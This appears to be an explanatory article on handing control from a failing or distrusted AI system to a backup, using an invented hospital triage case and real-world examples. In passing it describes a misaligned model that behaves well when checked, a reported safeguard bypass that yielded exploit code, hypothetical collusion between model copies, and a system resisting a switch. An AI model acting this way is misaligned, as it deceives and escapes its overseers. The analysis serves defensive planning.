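# Handing control from a failing AI system to a backup, and proving the backup is ready

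## What a handover involves

In a handover, control of a task passes from the AI system that normally does it to whatever does it when that system cannot or should not. The cause may be a crash, a slow loss of quality, a loss of trust in the system, or an order to stop using it. Organisations planned for such events long before they used AI. NIST's *Contingency Planning for Information Systems* (2010), a bulletin from the US standards agency, lists the usual stopgaps for a failed computer system: move it to another site, run its functions on other equipment, or do the work by hand. Control engineers, who design the software that steers aircraft and robots, have worked on handovers that must happen within seconds, often without a person's help. AI complicates both kinds of planning because a language model can keep producing fluent, well-formed output after it has stopped being right.

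### The parts

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called out the altitude, and an instructor flying nearby radioed three times for the student to recover. Neither warning could help, because both went to the pilot, the one component that had failed. A separate system then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, took over the controls, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

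The pilot in this story was the primary, the system (here a person) that normally does the work. The collision-avoidance system supplied the other three parts: a monitor, which checks the primary and its surroundings for signs that a switch is needed; a switching rule, which states when control leaves the primary or returns to it; and a backup, which takes over. A backup can be another AI model, simpler software, a manual procedure or a person. The backup that takes over in a given handover is called the successor. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to the dual-control car in which people learn to drive.

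The backup can be simpler than the primary. In the Simplex architecture, a standard design of this kind, it is a deliberately plain controller that engineers can verify. For machines run by foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives emergency braking and a safe hover as examples of backups. The paper also separates capability from authority. The model proposes actions, but it has the authority to carry them out only while the monitor's conditions hold.

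Braking and hovering both aim at a safe state, a condition the system can stay in without causing harm, such as a vehicle stopped off the road. The backup has to start early enough to reach that state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has broken no limit because it has hit nothing, but even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 125 metres to stop. The recoverable set is the set of situations from which the backup can still keep the system safe or make it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it exactly as a set R of permitted states such that the backup, starting from any state in R, keeps the system in R. R therefore depends on the backup, and worse brakes make it smaller. A rule that switches to the backup only once a limit is broken will usually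 do so after the system has left R.

### An invented hospital

The following example applies these terms outside aviation. The case and all its figures are made up. A hospital service receives 2,400 messages a day from patients, and a hosted language model sorts them by urgency. The model runs on its provider's computers, and the hospital reaches it over the internet. Five per cent of the messages, or 120 a day, are urgent, and each must reach a nurse within 30 minutes. The hospital has three candidate backups: an earlier model from the same provider, a model from another provider, and a set of keyword rules (flagging "chest pain", for example) with a nurse reading the queue.

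If the messages arrived evenly, the service would receive 100 an hour, five of them urgent. A half-hour outage would leave 50 unsorted, including two or three urgent ones. In practice messages arrive in bunches, so an outage at a busy time, such as Monday morning, would leave more unsorted.

The hospital has no safe state quite like a car parked off the road. If sorting stops, urgent messages keep waiting in the queue, so the nearest equivalent is a nurse who reads every message fast enough. The recoverable set does have a counterpart. An urgent message that has waited 28 minutes is still within the limit, but if the backup needs five minutes to sort it and get it to a nurse, it can no longer reach the nurse in time.

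### The stages

A handover has six stages. First, a monitor or a person notices the trouble. A rule or a person then decides to switch. Before the successor may act, the operator removes the primary's ability to act, which engineers call fencing. The work then moves to the successor, along with the queue, records and permissions it needs. The successor runs for as long as the trouble lasts. Finally, the operator returns the work to the primary or keeps the successor permanently.

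NIST divides the same process into three phases. Activation and notification covers noticing and deciding, recovery covers transferring and running, and reconstitution covers the return. No phase is specifically for cutting off the old system. This omission does little harm when a fire or flood has already stopped that system, but an AI primary may still be running, with passwords that still work, when the backup starts.

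For the hospital, the early stages must all fit within the same 30 minutes. Suppose the monitor takes five minutes to raise an alarm, an on-call engineer takes ten to confirm it and decide whether to switch, cutting off the failing system takes one, and the transfer takes five. After those 21 minutes, 35 messages are waiting, and the oldest has nine minutes left. A faster backup would shorten only the five-minute transfer. Automating the decision would save more time, but the Amazon Web Services guidance page *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* advises caution about automatic switching, because switching on a false alarm can interrupt the service and lose data. Many operators therefore leave the decision to a person and automate everything after it.

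### Failover, fallback and standby

Failover means switching to another copy of the primary, or to an equivalent that is already in regular use. Fallback means switching to a different and usually weaker way of doing the work, one the operator rarely uses. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* illustrates fallback with an airport whose display boards go dark. Staff write the flights on whiteboards, which are hard to read and keep current, and people make copying mistakes. The airport still needs this fallback because passengers have to find their gates.

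Amazon's engineers almost entirely avoid fallback in their own software, mainly because nobody runs it until something else is already breaking, so a bug in it can go unnoticed for months or years. Such a bug is a hidden fault, which is a defect in an idle backup that shows only when someone tests or uses the backup.

Whether a backup counts as failover or fallback depends partly on how regularly it is used. The second provider's model is a fallback for the hospital if it has never sorted a live message. It becomes a failover option once it sorts a regular share of them and nurses act on the results. Where a fallback is unavoidable, AWS recommends converting it to failover in the same way, by running both paths all the time and treating both as valid sources of answers.

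Backups also differ in how ready they are. A cold standby has not started, a warm standby is loaded but idle, and a hot standby runs in step with the primary. For a hosted language model, a cold standby might be a signed contract with no working connection. A warm standby would have a live account and a tested prompt but receive no messages. A hot standby would receive every message, and the hospital would set its answers aside until it needed them.

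Keeping a backup ready costs money. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* rates cold sites as low in cost and long in set-up time, warm sites as medium on both, and hot sites as medium to high in cost and short in set-up time. AWS's *Defining your DR strategy* gives rough times for a similar range of options. The match in the table is approximate because AWS's labels differ slightly. Its "warm standby" is a small copy that is already running.

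| Standby | Closest arrangement at AWS | Time to take over | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Backups only; staff build everything on the day | Under 24 hours (86,400 seconds) | Low |
| Between cold and warm | Data kept in step, servers switched off | Tens of minutes | Medium |
| Warm | Small working copy, enlarged on the day | Minutes | High |
| Hot | Full copy already serving users | Zero or near zero | Higher |

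These figures are for ordinary cloud applications, not language models, but they still rule out some choices. A cold standby that took the full day would make nearly all of the hospital's 120 urgent messages late, and an arrangement that needs tens of minutes could use up the whole allowance by itself. Costs may also differ for language models. Where a provider bills by use, an idle warm standby costs the customer little, whereas a hot one adds 2,400 paid requests a day.

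NIST's guide suggests deciding how long an outage to accept by drawing two curves. One is the cost of disruption, which rises with the length of the outage, and the other is the cost of recovery, which falls as the operator accepts a longer outage. The guide marks the point where they cross as the balance. This point is only a rough guide, because the total cost is lowest where one more minute of outage would cost as much as recovering one minute sooner, and the curves cross there only if they happen to have the right shapes.

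### Five ways a primary fails

The speed of takeover matters for some failures and hardly at all for others. A primary system may stop answering, slow down or degrade, or give plausible wrong answers. It may become untrustworthy because an attacker has compromised it or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its operators did not intend. Its maker or a government may also withdraw it.

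A primary that stops answering is the easiest failure to handle. The operator retries the request, then fails over to another copy. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 96 per cent affected only one endpoint, the address where customers send requests, so a working copy elsewhere would often have been available. Automatic monitoring caught only about 74 per cent of the incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues infer from the many generic server errors that the system kept routing requests to engines that could not serve them.

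In the other large study of this kind, systems slowed down more often than they stopped responding. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and classed 49.8 per cent of the serious ones as degraded performance and 35.7 per cent as failed deployments. When performance degrades, there is no obvious moment to switch. If the hospital's model handled messages one at a time, it would keep up with the 100 arriving each hour as long as each took no more than 36 seconds. At 40 seconds it would clear only 90 an hour, and after four and a half hours new messages would wait 30 minutes. The right response is to set a threshold on the queue's growth, and perhaps to move part of the load.

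A model may be withdrawn even when it is working perfectly. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* recounts how the AI company Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to comply with a US export-control directive. A second copy of the same model can't serve as the backup in such a case, because the order applies to every copy. The operator needs a different model that is suitable for permanent use, since the primary may never come back.

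Plausible wrong answers are harder to handle than any of these because, unlike a crash, they give no obvious sign of failure. Chen and colleagues classed 14.5 per cent of serious incidents as this type and found that users often noticed them. Across all the generative-AI incidents in the study, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent, compared with 13.7 per cent for Microsoft's other cloud services. The gap may have narrowed since, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview at the time. But the AI monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0 per cent against 3.8 per cent, so making them more sensitive would not have been a simple solution.

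Suppose an update to the hospital's model raises the share of urgent messages it misses from 2 per cent to 10, or from about two a day to twelve. Every request still gets a prompt, well-formed reply. Leaving aside messages wrongly marked urgent, the number marked urgent falls from about 118 a day to 108, but a count of that size varies by about eleven from day to day by chance alone. A nurse who reread 100 randomly chosen "not urgent" messages each day would find a missed one about every second day. In a week, the model would miss 84 urgent messages. After switching to a backup, someone would still have to work out when the errors began and reread everything the model had sorted since. If the backup were a second copy of the same model, it would repeat the mistakes.

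A compromised or misaligned primary may behave well whenever someone checks it, so the monitor cannot rely on anything it reports about itself, including its stated confidence. It may also still be able to do damage. Cutting off a crashed model is simple, but a compromised one holds live passwords and perhaps write access to patient records. The operator has to revoke these before the backup starts, even if that interrupts the service. The transfer also needs care, because notes or instructions written by the old primary could pass the problem to the backup.

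Control engineering has a partial answer to this. Hobbs and colleagues describe safety mechanisms that check the primary's commands against fixed limits, regardless of the reasons behind them, so the guarantee holds whatever the primary is. This works where safety can be measured, such as keeping two aircraft 30 metres apart. The hospital has no such formula for whether "a bit breathless since Tuesday" is urgent. Judging the message takes the same kind of skill that the primary was there to supply, so the check needs a second judge that does not depend on the first. Even then, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* acknowledges that some properties depend on information that is not available while the system runs. For the hospital, that information is the patient's actual condition, which the staff may learn only hours later.

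## Deciding what the backup must do, and choosing one

The operator should write down what the backup must do before considering who or what could do it. A hospital that first works out what must keep happening to patients' messages will consider a nurse with a screen as well as other models, and for some failures the nurse is the best choice. It would miss that option if it began by asking which other model to use.

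### The requirement list

IT departments already set two targets when they plan for disasters, and ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* defines both. The recovery time objective is the target time for restoring a service, and the recovery point objective is the most data the organisation can accept losing. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, adds the "minimum viable company", the assets and services that must be restored for operations to continue. For a company that depends on AI, he includes prompts, configuration data, service accounts and access keys.

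These targets suit a database, which is either back or not. A backup for a language model may do the work less well, or do it well for an afternoon and badly for a month, so the list needs more entries. For the invented hospital it might look like this:

| Requirement | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Longest tolerable gap | Backup working within 21 minutes, no messages lost |
| Speed | At least 120 messages an hour |
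| Smallest acceptable function | Mark urgent messages, missing at most 5 per cent of them |
| Duration | Three hours without notice; 19 days or more after a withdrawal |
| Authority | May reorder the queue; may not reply, close messages or change records |
| Safe stop instead? | Only with about seven people answering phones |

The 21 minutes are the time the handover took in the earlier example, when the oldest message had nine minutes left. Whether nine minutes is enough depends on how fast the backup works once it starts. Suppose the backup is a nurse who reads messages in order of arrival, *m* of them an hour, while 100 an hour keep coming in. A message that arrives *t* minutes after the failure then waits

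W = 21 + t × (100/m − 1) minutes

before the nurse opens it. At 30 seconds a message, *m* is 120, and the nurse catches up after about two hours. At 45 seconds, *m* is 80 and the wait keeps growing, so every urgent message that arrives more than 36 minutes after the failure is late. A second nurse would solve the problem. With only a starting time on the list, the slower nurse would have looked good enough. Real messages also come in bunches, which makes 120 an hour a bare minimum.

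The hospital's model may also summarise messages, suggest a department and draft replies, but the backup only has to separate urgent messages from the rest, because the other tasks don't get an urgent message to a nurse. Marking 480 messages a day as urgent, four times the true number, would waste nurses' time, but if the backup missed urgent messages, a patient could die.

The tolerable number of misses depends on how long the backup runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of about two to three hours in early September 2026, according to ITPro. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 lasted much longer, from 12 June to 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In three hours the hospital receives 300 messages, 15 of them urgent, and a backup that misses 5 per cent of urgent messages would probably miss one or none. In 19 days it receives 45,600 messages, 2,280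 of them urgent. The same backup would miss 114, compared with about 46 for the primary at its usual 2 per cent.

Staffing needs also depend on how long the backup runs. At 30 seconds a message, reading a full day's messages takes 20 hours. A hospital can cover an afternoon of this by pulling people off other work, but 19 days of messages would take 380 hours to read without breaks. The hospital may therefore need two backups, a nurse for the first few hours and another model for anything longer.

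The backup's permissions should have their own line on the list because it does not need every permission the primary had. If the backup puts messages in the wrong order, a nurse can notice and correct it, but if it closes a message, nobody may ever look at that message again. The hospital should give the backup its own account with only the listed permissions, and store whatever the backup needs outside the primary. Johnny Yu, a research manager at the analyst firm IDC, tells ITPro that, as far as he knows, a customer cannot simply transfer login credentials or the state of a conversation to another model.

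The last line of the table covers whether the operator needs a working backup at all. A model that drafts routine letters can stop, because someone can write the letters the next day. The hospital could also close its message service and ask patients to phone, but stopping safely would take more staff than running a backup. At 100 four-minute calls an hour, the phones would keep nearly seven people busy, and somebody would still have to read the messages already in the queue.

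### The candidates

The ratings below are rough judgements for a text-sorting task like the hospital's. Speed of start assumes that staff have prepared the backup beforehand.

| Candidate | Capability | Trust | Independence | Running cost | Speed of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, same provider | Slightly to much lower | Longer record in use | Low | Low | Seconds |
| Smaller model on own computers | Lower, perhaps enough for a narrow task | Depends on testing | Fairly high | Medium | Seconds to minutes |
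| Another provider's model | Can be equal | Needs separate vetting | Medium | Low to medium | Seconds |
| Keyword rules | Low | High, since staff can read every rule | High | Very low | Immediate |
| Nurse reading the queue | High, but slow | High while skills last | High | High | Minutes |
| Safe stop | None | High if tested | High | The cost of work not done | Immediate |

An earlier version of the model is the easiest backup to arrange, but how much capability it gives up varies widely with the task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The older version scored 83.5 per cent against 89.3 on a test of operating a computer, and 17.9 per cent against 41.3 on the Remote Labor Index, which uses the kind of projects freelancers do remotely. An operator whose task resembled the first test might hardly notice the difference, while one whose task resembled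 the second would lose more than half of the successful work. A general ranking of models can't show which case applies, so the hospital would have to run both versions on its own past messages.

Models with equal scores aren't necessarily interchangeable either. The software engineer Addy Osmani endorses a comparison that describes Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as similar on benchmarks but completely different to work with. This is opinion, and it concerns programming more than sorting messages. Still, a prompt that staff have tuned for one model may lead another to mark different messages as urgent. Using another provider's model as the backup therefore means writing and maintaining a second prompt.

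Keyword rules have the opposite strengths. Staff can read every rule and know exactly what the software will do, and it runs without a provider. The rules will catch "chest pain" but miss "a bit breathless since Tuesday". They work better alongside the nurse than as a replacement. If they moved 80 per cent of urgent messages to the top, about three of the 15 urgent messages in a three-hour outage would stay in the ordinary queue.

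Cost is unlikely to determine the hospital's choice of backup. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If each message with its instructions took 1,000 tokens and each answer 50, sorting all 2,400 messages would cost $24 a day. Even running a second model at that price continuously would cost far less than 20 hours of a nurse's time. Preparing and checking the backup would cost more, in staff time, than running it. The nurse remains a candidate because a person can work without any model, provided that years of relying on the primary have not eroded the skill.

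### Matching the backup to the failure

In an ordinary outage, the operator has no reason to doubt the primary's judgement and wants to lose as little function as possible. A weaker backup would make more mistakes without reducing any risk, so the natural choice is an equally capable model, preferably running on different servers.

If the operator has lost trust in the primary, a backup with similar ability and training looks less attractive, because it may have the same bad tendency and be just as able to hide it. A weaker model that staff have studied for longer can do less harm, and people have a better chance of spotting its mistakes. Keyword rules are even easier to trust because they have no hidden aims. These simpler backups do worse work, but the operator knows more about them.

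A weaker model can still have the fault that caused the switch, so an operator who switches because of a particular behaviour has to test the backup for it. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company used this result to argue that the bypass was minor, a conclusion in which it had an obvious interest. If the result is right, replacing Fable with one of those models would have left the reported behaviour in place.

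When an update makes the primary worse, the previous version is a good candidate for the backup. The hospital's staff know that it missed 2 per cent of urgent messages, compared with 10 per cent after the update. Going back to an earlier version works only if staff know when the trouble began. Thiemann points out that after an attacker has tampered with a system's data, the most recent backup may contain the tampered data.

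Withdrawals leave little time to choose a backup. Anthropic received the order to suspend access to Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company statement reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The order applied immediately to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The company's other models stayed available, so an older Claude model would have worked as a backup that evening. Customers could not have known this in advance, since an order might as easily have covered the whole company.

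### The case for compulsory backups

A 2024 proposal called safe fallback would have regulators require companies that provide AI services to prepare substitutes. It concerns a future in which AI systems check for card fraud, control drug doses and help run power stations. Switching off a dangerous system would cause great harm, perhaps including deaths. Its developer would lose income immediately, while much of the harm from leaving it on would fall on other people, so the developer might wait too long to switch it off. If developers had to pay for a substitute and test it beforehand, they and governments could switch off a dangerous system sooner. The rule would be modelled on the requirement that hospitals have backup power.

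In the proposal's example, a company uses GPT-5 to look for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch an attack. It notifies the customers who use the model for cyberdefence and reroutes their requests to GPT-4, adjusting the prompts to suit the older model. OpenAI also makes its detector for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) more sensitive, and the customer puts human security experts on call. GPT-5 returns to service once OpenAI has analysed the threat and fixed the cause. Both companies planned and tested these steps in advance.

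The author offered the idea tentatively. The most serious doubt is that after five years of models that might be misaligned, the newest model that people definitely trust could be many generations old, and going back to it would badly damage the service. The author also asked whether the same jailbreak would work on the older model, whether a capable system would resist the switch, and how many expensive chips would have to sit idle. The scheme would do little about a misaligned model running on computers its developer doesn't control.

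A backup that reduces the cost of switching off a suspect system also lowers the probability of a fault needed to justify doing so. If *p* is the chance that the suspicion is correct, *H* the harm if it is correct and the system stays on, and *C* the cost of switching the system off, then switching off is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C/H*. With a harm of $1 billion and a cost of $100 million, the threshold is 10 per cent. A backup that cut the cost to $10 million would lower it to 1 per cent.

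Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of switching but only a tenth of the harm. Without a backup, it gains nothing by acting unless it is certain, because its share of the harm is $100 million, the same as the cost of acting. With the backup, it acts once its suspicion reaches 10 per cent, which is still ten times the level at which the public would want the system off. A duty to hold a backup would therefore need an accompanying rule about when to use it.

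The backup's age also matters in this calculation. If the trusted model is so old that switching to it costs $60 million, the developer's threshold rises back to 60 per cent. How quickly the cost rises as the model ages depends on the task. Patients will describe chest pain in much the same way in five years, so an old model could probably still sort their messages. But in cyberdefence, attackers would be using newer models, and GPT-4 might have to defend a company against attacks it could not recognise. Cyberdefence, the proposal's worked example, is therefore one of the hardest cases for its own remedy, and the human experts on call would have to handle much of the defence.

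The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a partial real-world test. The US government ordered the withdrawal without waiting for customers to have backups, and Anthropic complied the same day. The lack of a compulsory scheme did not prevent the shutdown, but it left customers to find their own substitutes. The case is weaker evidence about a developer that privately doubts its model but is under no order to withdraw it, which is the situation the proposal mainly addresses.

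A developer also can't prepare everything a backup needs. It can keep an older model running and publish tested prompts for it, but it can't find the hospital a nurse at 3 a.m. or decide how many missed messages the hospital will accept. A rule for developers alone would tend to produce backups from the same provider, which are useless when that provider is down.

### Anthropic's request-by-request switching

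Anthropic now does something close to the proposal's rerouting many times a day, but for single requests. Its Fable models run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check every request for dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists these subjects as offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons, attempts to copy the model by extracting its reasoning, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch to another model.

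When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the system reruns the request on a less capable model from the Opus line. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

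The choice of backup depends on the kind of danger. Fable currently sends hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for the next tier down. Opus 5 and 5.5 pass some hacking requests to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 passes sensitive biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 of the long research tasks that could create a serious risk. Opus 5 and 5.5 have no fallback for attempts to extract their reasoning.

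When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, it also had a safeguard that users could not see. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, its 319-page safety document, that it would make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage. WinBuzzer gives Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Accounts differ on what happened to those requests. WinBuzzer describes degraded or altered answers, while *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a switch to a less capable model.

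After protests from AI researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy within days and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and software customers would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. That is a real advantage, but an operator who sees worse answers without a notice can't tell a deliberate restriction from a failing primary, and might start an unnecessary handover.

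The visible safeguards also caught many innocent requests. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August it announced a retrained classifier that, in its own testing, cut biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85 per cent across its products. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists questions about symptoms and laboratory results among those that should now get through more often. The 85 per cent figure does not measure how well Opus answered after a switch, or how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses.

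If the hospital had used Fable 5 that summer, it would have had a particular problem, because nearly everything its patients write is about symptoms. It would also have had to set up the fallback itself, because customers who connect their own software through Anthropic's API get no automatic switch unless they configure one. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a developer guide from launch day, that a blocked request returns code 200, which normally means success. A monitor that counted only error codes would show a healthy service while patients' messages came back unsorted.

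### How far this practice prepares anyone for a full takeover

Regular switching exercises parts of a handover that an idle backup never uses. Opus receives real requests, the customer's software has to accept its answers, and the system records which model replied. If the hospital's prompt didn't work with Opus, someone would probably find out during normal use. By the earlier distinction, this moves the arrangement partway from fallback towards failover.

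Fallback handles far fewer requests than a takeover would, however. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. If Fable became unavailable, Opus would have to serve every session, at least 20 times as many as it serves through fallback. Bricken and colleagues note that the automatic switch fails when the backup is overloaded or the customer has used up its rate limit, the number of requests the provider allows in a given time. A customer whose rate limit covers a few flagged requests may reach it within minutes of a full takeover, just as every other Fable customer is moving to Opus.

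The requests are also an unusual sample, since most flagged requests concern hacking or biology. A programmer who had seen Opus handle hundreds of them would know little about how it handles everything else. The feature in the guide starts only when a classifier refuses a request, which requires the provider's checking and routing to be working. A customer needs separate code to handle a primary that times out, gives bad answers or no longer exists.

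Bricken and colleagues also warn about gaps in customers' own software. Each request must include its own fallback setting, which customers can easily leave out of retry buttons or follow-up calls. If several AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) share a session, only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the backup, and the others stay on Fable. That is sensible for one dangerous request, but if Fable itself were no longer trusted, it would leave most of the suspect system running. Switching individual requests also never cuts off the primary, so it gives no practice at that stage of a handover.

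### What rules and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act mentions backups but does not require them. Article 15(4) requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, a phrase that sets no measurable standard for a backup. It adds that redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Recital 75*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to stop safely. A developer could therefore try to meet the duty with a safe stop, even where stopping leaves patients waiting. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

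The duty does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in employment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, when the main stages of the Act's implementation are due to be complete, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date for a hospital's sorting system would depend on its legal classification.

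The US standards agency, NIST, gives more detailed guidance, but following it is voluntary. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI systems from outside suppliers, safe ways to retire a system, and evidence that a system can fail safely. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* quotes another item, under which organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and people should know who is responsible for doing so. The framework also calls for organisations to consider workable alternatives that use no AI, which for the hospital would mean the nurse and the keyword rules.

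NIST's companion documents, as copied at myctrl.tools, come closer to addressing readiness. The Playbook suggests regularly reviewing both the plans for backup systems and the thresholds for bypassing a system. The list of actions for generative AI includes policies to test and manage the risks of rollover and fallback. All of this is voluntary, and NIST is revising the framework.

Financial firms in the EU have a firmer duty under Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They must have an exit strategy for outside IT services that support critical or important functions, covering both the provider's failure and a decline in service quality. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, and test and review the plan. A bank's hosted language model that screens payments for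 fraud would probably fall under this rule. But an orderly exit can take months, so the bank also needs a backup that can take over immediately if the model stops working.

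## Checking that the backup will not fail with the primary

A backup is useful only if it works when the primary doesn't. Operators often estimate how much of the time both systems will be down by multiplying their failure rates. This assumes the systems fail independently, meaning that an outage of one doesn't make an outage of the other more likely. A common-cause failure, such as a fire in a data centre that houses both systems, breaks this assumption. Even if common causes produce only a small share of the primary's outages, they may account for most of the time when both systems are down.

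### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

Suppose the hospital's primary is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time and its backup 1 per cent. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.005 per cent of the time, or about 26 minutes a year. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the primary's outages also take out the backup. Let *p* be the primary's unavailability, *q* the backup's unavailability for reasons of its own, and β the share of the primary's outages that spread to the backup. If shared outages last about as long as the others, the fraction of time with both down is

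P = p × [β + (1 − β) × q]

With *p* = 0.005, *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, P is 0.000545, so both systems are down at once about 0.0545 per cent of the time, or nearly 4.8 hours a year. About 480 messages would arrive in those hours, 24 of them urgent. If the two failed independently, they would both be down for about 26 minutes a year, and about two urgent messages would arrive in that time.

Reliability engineers call β the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its twin. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, uses values from about 0.5 to 10 per cent for hardware, depending on how well the designers have separated the parts. The hospital's 10 per cent is at the top of that range, but its true figure could be higher because it rents both models and, unlike those designers, has no control over them.

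The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for. A backup that was ten times more reliable, down only 0.1 per cent of the time, would save the hospital 21 minutes a year. Halving β would save more than two hours. Even a perfectly reliable backup would leave 4.4 hours a year with nothing working if 10 per cent of the primary's outages still spread to it. The hospital would do about as well with a nurse who was unavailable one hour in ten, provided that her absences had nothing to do with the model's outages. (The 1 per cent figure for an idle backup is itself uncertain unless someone tests the backup regularly.)

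An operator can rarely measure β from experience. If the primary had 20 outages in a year and the backup worked through all of them, β could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The operator therefore has to look for shared causes directly.

### Identical copies: Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, took off on 4 June 1996 with two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's position and movement. They had identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the other, which was on hot standby.

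About 30 seconds after lift-off, the active unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. The number was too large, and the unit shut down. The main computer could not switch to the standby, because the standby had shut down 0.07 seconds earlier on the same calculation. The computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

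The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996), explains that the code came from the older Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly and so kept the number within range. On Ariane 5 the calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The board also criticised the rule that a unit should shut down when it detected an error. That rule makes sense for random hardware faults, because the other unit is probably healthy. Here both units were running the same faulty code on nearly the same data.

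In nuclear digital control systems, the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy, according to operating experience cited in *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company preprint about an AI system for engineering work. The established defence is to build the copies differently.

A second copy of a hosted model protects the hospital from a broken server but not from a bad update that the provider sends to every copy.

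### Programs written by different people

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as an operator might expect. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases.

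Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, compared with the roughly 130 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed. At the 99 per cent confidence level, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

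A second program was still valuable. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while an average pair failed together on about 13. If a system could always pick the program that was right, adding the second program would have cut failures by a factor of more than 50. If the two had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 2,000.

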